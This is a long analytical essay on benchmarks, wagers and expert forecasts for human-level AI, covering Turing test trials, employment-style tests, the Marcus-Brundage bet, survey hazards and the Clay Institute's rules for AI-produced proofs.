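The main weakness of these trials is that the researchers wrote the persona. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) avoided this by having ChatGPT 5.2 write its own prompt from the instructions meant for human players. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the person's. The test was in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for the model, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

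The long games are better evidence than a five-minute chat, but weaker than they look. Judges asked only about five questions each, so the games held little conversation. With so few judges, the true share of correct answers could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The judges also relied heavily on slang and missing commas, which misled them more often than it helped. Those who tested for known weaknesses of language models did somewhat better.

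Machines were much less convincing in speech, at least those available in 2025. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that, in English, listeners judged the best system to be human 37.8% of the time and real speakers 86.7% of the time. Turing deliberately excluded voices from his game, so these results don't count against a pass.

### Why a five-minute pass does not settle the 2029 wager

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on a stricter test for a bet. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes it by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000.

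Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. A committee with one member from each side, and a third in between, picks three judges and three human rivals for the computer. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
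2. Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The second condition is demanding. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart, and each ranked them at random and called the lowest one the machine, the computer would meet both conditions only about 56% of the time. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass. Such a computer would pass at least one of three trials about 92% of the time, but all three only about 18% of the time.

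Judges in the five-minute trials had to divide their attention between two conversations. In two hours with one candidate, a judge can teach it a new game, return to something it said an hour earlier or ask for details of a job it claims to have had. The extra time might not help, since LLaMa did exactly as well with ordinary judges in fifteen minutes as in five.

The choice of judges may matter more. The committee can pick people who know how language models fail, while most trials so far used students or online volunteers. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises several earlier trials on similar grounds and calls one "a very simple version of the Turing test". Segersven and Henttonen also mention a trial among rock climbers, in which the model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

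Nobody seems to have held a session under the wager's rules, so the challenge is unmet. A leading model might well pass if somebody held one. Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass, and in 2014 he rejected one such claim, for the chatbot Eugene Goostman, although accepting it would have helped him win.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested in 2005 replacing the Turing test with an *employment test*. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they can do measures their progress. In a lecture, Nilsson gave examples including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper.

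Nilsson's test, which measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, is a better criterion than conversation because it is hard to do a job by imitation alone. Nobody seems to publish that fraction, but it would be well below 100%, since robots still can't reliably clean an unfamiliar kitchen, let alone help a roofer.

The closest thing to a score covers only work done on a computer. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 paid freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and data analyses. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

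The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, Fable 5.2's score is equivalent to about 99 successes, up from about 6 for the best agent in 2025. Anthropic was reporting on its own model, but the increase is far too large for favourable settings to explain most of it.

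Even so, completing 41.3% of projects acceptably does not mean an AI could do 41.3% of jobs. A freelancer with that success rate would complete three projects in a row acceptably only about 7% of the time, and would soon lose their clients. The index also leaves out physical work and most of what happens between projects, such as dealing with colleagues or finding out what a client really wants.

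Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and published the results on 17 November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff marked each result by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the full standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a hired contractor at analysing a data centre.

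The averages are consistent with the lack of a single pass because a report can earn most of the marks and still fail to make its main finding clear. Epoch AI found that models often struggled to identify the findings that mattered. They also tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own work to better work by people. It is hard to improve work without recognising what would be better, so these faults may matter more in a long job than in a short project.

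Epoch AI's test is narrower than the index, because it covers the work of one research institute and the institute's staff set the standard. But it is closer to Nilsson's in that it measures whether an employer would accept the work from an employee.

### A robot student and an AI entrepreneur

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the *robot college student test* in 2012. A robot passes when it can enrol at a human university, take classes in the same way as people do and get its degree, as quoted in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013). Language models would probably do well in most written exams today, but the test also involves attending classes, doing laboratory work and remembering last year's courses. The Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted a humanoid robot called Xueba 01 to a four-year doctoral programme in 2025, but the test requires a degree, and no robot seems to have earned one in the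 way Goertzel described.

A degree may also mean less for a machine than for a person. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns in a chapter for the OECD that human exams are meant to tell people apart or to judge whether someone is fit for a role. Such exams can skip skills that almost everyone has. An employer assumes that a graduate engineer can follow a conversation and remember yesterday's meeting, but a machine with the same marks may not be able to do either.

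Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test of practical ability in 2023. The machine gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. That involves finding a product, dealing with manufacturers, running the advertising and handling complaints. No AI appears to have done this.

Real trials have been much smaller. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of Claude ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, though staff could still talk them into bad deals. Those models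 are now at least a year old, and current ones would probably run such a shop better.

Suleyman's test is easy to score, but one success would be weak evidence of skill. If a hundred people each gave an agent $100,000 and every agent had a 1% chance of making $1 million, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. A fair trial would have to count the failures too.

### Gary Marcus's lists of tasks

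The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a sceptic about current AI, has preferred lists of tasks to single tests. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by then, and named five tasks. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them. Other people raised the pool to $500,000 (Marcus and Wadhwa, *Fortune*, 2022), but Musk did not reply.

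Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a different bet on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, four of them from the 2022 list. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. The two allow some tailoring to a task, but not ten completely separate systems. They suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's time per task. A panel of judges will decide the outcome and can count a task as feasible even if nobody has done it.

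Neither party seems to have published a scorecard in 2026. In the table, a task is "disputed" if machines can do much of it but nobody has shown that they meet the whole condition.

| Task | On the 2022 list? | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an unseen film and explain its plot and characters | Yes | Disputed | No published test on whole films found |
| Do the same for a new novel | Yes | Disputed, probably met | Models can take in a whole novel at once |
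| Write *New York Times*-quality obituaries with no invented facts | No | Disputed | Fluent writing, but unsupported claims persist |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | No | Disputed | 100% on ARC-AGI-3, failure on a new card game |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | No | Disputed | Courts have found invented cases in many filings |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Yes | Unmet | A browser and a C compiler, both imperfect |
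| Write Pulitzer-level books | No | Unmet | No known example |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | No | Unmet | No known example |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries | No | Disputed | Famous proofs, but nothing similar in science |
| Turn arbitrary written proofs into checkable code | Yes | Disputed, probably met | The Lean proofs of 2026 |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | 2022 only | Unmet | Robots that can't yet cook simple meals reliably |

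The main gap for the two tasks marked "probably met" is the lack of a formal test. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* already gave a 99% chance that AI would manage the novel before 2030. For the proofs, Marcus and Brundage later agreed that AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers that come from different areas of mathematics and use only results already in formal libraries or close to them. Nobody seems to have tried exactly this. One possible problem is that AI has to convert the written argument, whereas the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result took a different route from the paper.

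Invented facts are harder to rule out, because one is enough to fail. A headline on the psychology site PsyPost reports a study in which over 10% of the claims in Google's AI search summaries lacked support in the sources they cited. Google builds those summaries to be fast and cheap. An agent that looked up every case in a legal database would do far better, and the best agents plausibly meet the condition already.

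Games give the most mixed evidence. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer geohot (2026) notes that models have finally beaten Pokémon Red, but players have been publishing guides to that game for decades. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence because its games were new. In July, however, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concluded that AI struggles to learn from experience, based on the card game Earthborne Rangers.

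Whether AI has met the coding challenge depends on how strictly "reliably" and "bug-free" are read. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, AI agents had by early 2026 written a browser and a C compiler, though "not perfectly". Either would take a person weeks or months. By November, geohot had found that GPT-6.2 Astra was the only model tested whose code passed every hidden test for a course assignment. An assignment is much smaller than 10,000 lines, and code that passes every test may still have bugs. Very few professional programmers could meet the condition as written either, so the judges may accept a looser standard.

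Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If it can't write the books or the screenplays, it has to do everything else on the list, including making the Nobel-level discovery. The wager could therefore depend on whether the judges count a mathematical proof as a scientific discovery, and on how much human help they allow. Marcus is currently ahead. At the start of 2025 he also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

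Marcus could win even if AI had reached human level, because probably nobody alive could do eight of the ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults could do only four of them, that two need an expert, and that four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans".

### Ten abilities on one scale

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which of people's test scores rise and fall together. They score ten abilities, each worth up to 10%, so a machine that matched a well-educated adult in all ten would score 100%.

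| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Nobody seems to have published scores for later models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the figures from Hendrycks and colleagues. The current total is probably higher than 57%, since models have improved greatly at new puzzles and at using images, but two results more than a year old are a poor basis for estimating it.

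Unlike a pass-or-fail test, the scale shows where a model is weak. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it could not keep learning from one session to the next. An agent can now save notes in files, as Astra did in NetHack, but whether this is the same ability or a workaround is debatable.

Because all ten abilities count equally towards the total, a model could reach 90% and still be unable to remember anything new. Scores are also capped at the adult level, so the total doesn't reflect progress beyond it. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so the proofs of 2026 would not have added any points. The fuller version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell, so a machine could score 100% and still fail the coffee test.

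### Whether a varied set of tests is harder to pass

The usual objection to these proposals is that a machine can pass any single test without being generally intelligent. Deep Blue played chess better than anyone but could do nothing else. In the five-minute Turing trials, judges identified ELIZA, which follows a few simple rules, as human slightly more often than GPT-4o, which could write programs and translate dozens of languages.

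One reply is to use many different tests. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo argues in *AI Evaluation* (2014) that a task is only an instrument for measuring an ability, as a thermometer is for measuring temperature. Any one instrument may have its own flaw, but ten different instruments are unlikely to share it. If a cleverly engineered system without general ability had an independent, even chance of passing each of ten tests, it would pass eight or more only about 5% of the time.

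The chances are not really independent, though. Developers can work through a published list, and a company with enough money could train one model on all ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage try to prevent this by limiting cost and tailoring, but their limits apply to the work on each task and not to the training of the underlying model, which may already have included extensive practice on similar tasks.

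In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a test whose tasks are not announced in advance, which would make it harder to prepare for. A judge designs several days of work that can be done through an ordinary computer, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. The test combines Nilsson's emphasis on jobs with Turing's free choice of questions, and it measures learning as well as knowledge. Nobody seems to have run it yet, and one judge's choice would still cover only a small sample of jobs.

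A test made up of varied tasks can also be too strict. AI may come to do most valuable work better than people but still fail a few tasks that any adult finds easy, and it would then fail any test that requires passing every task. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that objects to measuring AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person and proposes a different measure.

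## What expert surveys and forecasts say about the remaining challenges

Some challenges, such as P versus NP and the coffee test, have no regularly updated score, so the main evidence about when they might be met is what informed people expect. Past forecasters were mostly too cautious about mathematics, but their errors about cars and robots are harder to summarise.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

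The largest survey took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. The researchers emailed 18,459 working addresses, so the response rate was 15%. Each person answered questions about four of 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

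A task counted as *feasible* if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought the chance of a task being feasible would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the chance that it would be feasible in 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

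Six tasks had dates more than ten years away, so the rest were due by 2033. (Elsewhere the paper counts only four such tasks, but it lists six.) Nine of the 39 closely match challenges in mathematics, research, games and robotics:

| Task | 50% date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2050 | Met |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Arguably met |
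| Research and write a paper fit for a leading machine-learning conference | 2042 | Not shown |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Unmet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | By 2033 | Very probably feasible |
| Match a novice at any new computer game within ten minutes | By 2033 | Disputed |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | By 2033 | Probably feasible |
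| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | By 2033 | Not shown |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | By 2033 | Not shown |

The first task was to take a list of famous open problems and solve one "without more input from humans". OpenAI gave its agents nearly that task before they solved the Navier-Stokes problem. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents took part, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. Strictly judged, the coordination might count as input, but the invariant subspace proof followed within three months. By either result, the task was met about 24 years early.

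One of the nine tasks is clearly met, two are probably feasible and two more are arguable. All five would be earlier than forecast. None of the nine is on time or late, but this is weak evidence about the respondents' judgement, because none of the forecast dates has necessarily passed and a task can't be late before its date.

### The 2016 survey, whose dates have started to pass

Researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, at high-school essays by 2026 and at driving a truck by 2027. AI did so early for essays and probably about on time for translation. Truck driving will probably be late if it has to include all roads and weather.

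*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* checked the survey's narrower tasks in early 2023. The surveyed researchers' predicted dates implied that nine would be done by then, and the scorer counted ten. Their *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the task was met, 0 if not), was 0.21. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Making every predicted wait 1.5 times longer or shorter would have worsened the score.

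Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* similarly judged the overall pace "just right", though this was partly because errors cancelled out. In the scorer's assessment, AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics.

### Forecasts made shortly before the 2026 results

The best recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its 339 members are computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys *superforecasters*, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. One of them, Dan Mayland, explained his answers in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

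| Forecast made in 2025 | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Clay problem by 2030 | 20.4% | 40% |
| The same by 2040 | 60% | 80% |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| The same in 2030 | 20% | 17.3% |

The experts disagreed widely about the Clay problems. A quarter put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The institute collected these answers between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (LEAP, 2025), about a year before OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof.

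Mayland's forecast was higher mainly because he took seriously a prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In early 2025, Hassabis suggested that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. The timing was nearly right, although OpenAI solved one first. Company leaders' predicted dates for driverless cars were much less reliable.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result on 8 September, but the panel's question is still formally open. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, at least two years after publication. The answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be no. Mayland had noticed the rule and gave that date a 2% chance, so that forecast will get an excellent score. Even 2030 could be too soon, since the institute took seven years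 to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), had a median forecast of December 2035. To count, the AI had to work independently and a journal had to publish the proof. Only 17 people had taken part, so the forecast adds little to the panel's answer.

The median expert was probably too optimistic about driverless taxis in 2027. Their share of trips was 0.27% in late 2024, so reaching the forecast 7.3% would take 27-fold growth in under three years. Waymo drove about 21 million driverless miles a quarter between June 2024 and September 2025 and about 48 million a quarter over the following nine months, which is growth of roughly 2.3 times a year. If the share of trips grew at the same rate, it would be about 2.4% in mid-2027, close to Mayland's figure. The true share may be higher because this estimate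 leaves out other companies and some of Waymo's newer cities. The survey question counts any taxi at Level 4 or above, so the answers don't indicate when taxis will be able to drive themselves in all conditions.

Forecasts about household robots are scarcer. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would cost about $20,000 by 2030. Nobody seems to have published a forecast for the test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and a robot's price is a poor guide to whether it could pass.

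### How to turn a forecast into a yearly hazard

Forecasts over different periods are easier to compare as yearly hazards. Suppose a forecaster gives a chance p that a challenge will be met within n years, and the hazard h is the same every year. The chance that it stays unmet throughout is (1 − h)^n, which must equal 1 − p. So

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

A 50% chance within ten years corresponds to a constant annual hazard of h = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%. Dividing 50% by ten understates the hazard, because 5% a year would give only about a 40% chance over the decade, since each year's 5% applies only if the challenge is still unmet.

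| Forecast | Yearly hazard if spread evenly |
|---|---|
| 2023 survey: long-standing mathematical problem, 50% in 27 years | 2.5% |
| 2023 survey: wiring a house, 50% in 17 years | 4.0% |
| Panel: Clay problem, 20.4% by the end of 2030 | 4.2% |
| Panel: Clay problem, 60% by the end of 2040 | 5.8% |

At 2.5% a year, the chance of a solution within three years of the 2023 survey was about 7%, so the solution was surprising but not extraordinary.

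The panel's answers don't fit the assumption of an even spread. If a problem has a 20.4% chance of being solved by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040, then one still unsolved at the end of 2030 has about a 50% chance of being solved in the next ten years. Its chance of being solved each year is then about 6.6%, up from 4.2% before 2030. The experts may have expected AI to keep improving, or they may have allowed for the Clay Institute's two-year wait.

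Very different beliefs can also produce the same ten-year figure. Someone who expects no chance of success for five years and then a hazard of 12.9% a year would say 50% within ten years. So might someone who thinks current methods will either succeed soon or never. The first person's hazard for next year is zero, and the second's is well above 6.7%. A single date therefore doesn't determine the chance of success next year.

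### Framing, missing respondents and unchecked tasks

The wording of a question can change the hazard as much as any real difference between challenges. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who named a year for each probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away, which implies hazards of 4.0% and 2.0% a year. The combined date was 2047, but it was 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task.

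The effect is less regular for single tasks. In 2016, the median researcher asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song said within ten years, but those asked how likely it was within ten years said 27.5%. The person who scored that survey compared ten forecasts in both forms. Asking for probabilities gave a later forecast in five cases, the same one in three and an earlier one in two.

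People who answer a survey may also differ from those who ignore it. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a $50 reward raised the response rate in a small test, so the group offered it to everyone. Even so, researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. That could matter because they are the most likely to have seen unreleased models. Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias, but they could compare only traits such as workplace, region and citations. They could not find out what the 85% who did not respond believed.

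A third weakness is that often nobody checks whether a task has become feasible. In 2016, researchers gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to beat people at the video game Angry Birds by early 2023. It had not, apparently because no large laboratory had seriously tried. The forecast was about what AI would be able to do, so the lack of a win does not show that it was wrong. The same problem affects StarCraft II and bridge. Respondents may also not know what AI has already done. In the 2022 survey, they expected some tasks to take years more, though the scorer judged them already complete. Nobody seems to have scored the 2023 tasks in the same way.

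The panel avoids some of this by asking questions whose answers can be checked later, but wording them that way can change their meaning. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that one question asked how panellists would later describe AI progress, while the report treated the answers as the probability of the progress itself. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording. Its AGI forecast also depends on what panellists will later say. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for when was 2050. The definition of AGI covers only non-physical work.

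### Whether the errors run one way

Forecasters seem to have been too cautious about mathematics and too hopeful about driving, with a mixed record on robots:

| Field | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2022: 2.3% to 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too cautious |
| Mathematics | 2023: long-standing problem solved by 2050 | Solved in 2026 | Too cautious |
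| Mathematics | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Close |
| Driving | 2016: trucks by 2027 | Not in all conditions | Probably too hopeful |
| Driving | 2025: 7.3% of ride-hailing trips in 2027 | On course for about 2.4% | Probably too hopeful |
| Robots | 2016: several robotics tasks | Behind schedule in 2023 | Too hopeful |
| Robots | 2025: Holson's "Robot Olympics" out of reach | Most tasks done, unreliably | Too cautious |

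The first row comes from a 169-person forecasting tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters gave the lower figure and subject experts the higher one. Both groups also underestimated language models on three other tests but overestimated progress in making cheap hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. This fits Mayland's explanation for his low taxi forecast, which was that capabilities can build up quickly while factories and regulators hold back their use.

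Forecasts were not always too cautious, even for software. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and one other test, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. These forecasts looked only about a year ahead, and forecasters had recent scores to extrapolate from. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

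Seven cases, two of them unfinished, are far too few to establish a difference between fields. The two large misses in mathematics are not independent, because both came from the same rapid improvement in reasoning models. The forecast dates also bias the comparison, because researchers expected famous mathematical problems to take decades and only an early success could have proved them wrong by now. The forecasts for trucks and the 2016 robotics tasks were shorter, so they could already have proved too early.

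Forecasters keep revising their predictions toward faster progress, which is stronger evidence that they are too cautious about software. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer. In spring 2026, the panel's experts expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. Their median forecast was that, by the end of the year, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

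Expert forecasts made before autumn 2026 therefore probably give dates for mathematics that are too late, though a forecast about "a Clay problem" is not specific to P versus NP. For physical tasks such as wiring a house, the record gives no good reason to raise or lower the 4.0% hazard.

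## Disputes over whether a challenge has been met

Nobody can score a forecast or work out a challenge's age until people agree on whether a machine has met it. Disagreements about this have five main causes:

- The wording leaves a case undecided. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball thought Claude Opus 4.5 at least met that definition, but Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, disagreed in January 2026.
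- Limits on cost or openness exclude a success. OpenAI's o3 exceeded the target score on ARC-AGI-1 but met neither of the contest's limits.
- People disagree about how much human help is acceptable. OpenAI is the named author of its Navier-Stokes paper, but the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.
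- Somebody changes the criterion after a success. Raj Reddy attached a hundred-language condition to the translating telephone in 2019, when phone apps could already interpret between some languages.
- Nobody has the job of judging. The Loebner Prize offered a silver medal for passing a typed Turing test, but the contest ended without awarding it. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), a forecasting question about the medal, closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

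### Metaculus's two questions about general AI

The forecasting website Metaculus runs two popular questions about when general AI will arrive. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

| Question | Test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | A Turing test like the one for the Loebner silver medal | Disputed |
| Weaker | 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | Very probably met |
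| Weaker | Beat 75% of students in SAT mathematics, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Score met, training condition doubtful |
| Weaker | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Not shown |
| Stronger | A two-hour Turing test with images and audio, and judges trying to expose the machine | Not shown |
| Stronger | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari | Not shown |
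| Stronger | Average 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects | Very probably met |
| Stronger | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Very probably met |

Metaculus' weaker question originally asked about "artificial general intelligence", and its web address still contains those words, but its title is now *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The tests seem to have stayed the same, but a pass will now support a smaller claim than the one people first forecast. Metaculus made the change before any system had passed all four tests, so it was not a reaction to a success.

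The stronger question has apparently become slightly easier. An earlier wording also required at least 75% in every exam subject, but the February 2026 wording, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, mentions only the average.

In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the weaker tests as met, leaving only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited them to three different models: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT. A current model could presumably do all three. The SAT condition's limit on past exams in the training data is a bigger obstacle, because a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten. Read strictly, the limit would exclude nearly every leading model for a reason that has little to do with ability.

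The Turing test is harder to settle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that it is the most difficult of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. The Loebner contest is no longer held, so someone at Metaculus has to decide which other trial is similar enough to count.

The stronger question does specify that Metaculus's administrators decide whether a Turing test trial was well designed. But it requires a system that can "reliably" pass, even though a single demonstration is enough, and an unreliable system could pass once by luck.

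Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, and Metaculus does not seem to have resolved either since. The forecasts have moved a good deal:

| Copy of the forecast | Weaker question, median | Stronger question, median |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, about 1,550 forecasters | 11 December 2026 | – |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | – |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

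The June figure comes from one Metaculus listing and the latest figures from another. Half of the latest forecasts for the weaker question fall between September 2026 and November 2029. Some of that spread may come from uncertainty about how Metaculus will apply the rules, which would make the median a poor guide to what AI can do.

Even a clear pass might not end the argument. A small Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not be comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

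### The Clay Institute's rules and the AI proofs

The Clay Mathematics Institute has much more detailed rules and a clear judge, itself. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in September 2018, a solution goes through these steps:

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute publishes it. The Institute can relax some conditions if experts advise that the solution is probably correct.
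2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians examine it.
3. It gains general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. The Institute may look at articles, conferences and awards to decide whether this has happened.
4. The Institute decides whether the solution deserves detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area.
5. The committee reports, and the Institute decides whether to award the prize.

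The solution must also answer the question in the official problem description. The Institute gives no reasons for its decisions and normally keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years, so an unsuccessful solver might never learn whether it objected to the proof, the credit or the use of AI.

The rules don't mention AI. They allow the Institute to give a prize to one person or divide it among several solvers, which presumably excludes a model but not the people who used it. The Institute must also consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights that somebody published earlier, and if so, it can share the prize with that person.

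That provision could matter for Navier-Stokes. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster insisted on crediting the key ideas behind OpenAI's proof to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reported that the Clay Institute would pay special attention to earlier findings like these. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the Institute called the problem "apparently" settled and said it would assess the proof and who deserves credit for it under its usual rules.

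The outside force in OpenAI's proof need not rule out a prize. The Institute's rules tie the prize to the official problem description, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), which includes such a force in the equations. The proof without a force followed 73 days later, so the dispute over the force makes little difference to the date, but it could greatly affect who gets the money.

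The Clay Mathematics Institute addressed the Riemann proof on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Institute does not consider formal verification enough for the prize. Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must gain broad acceptance.

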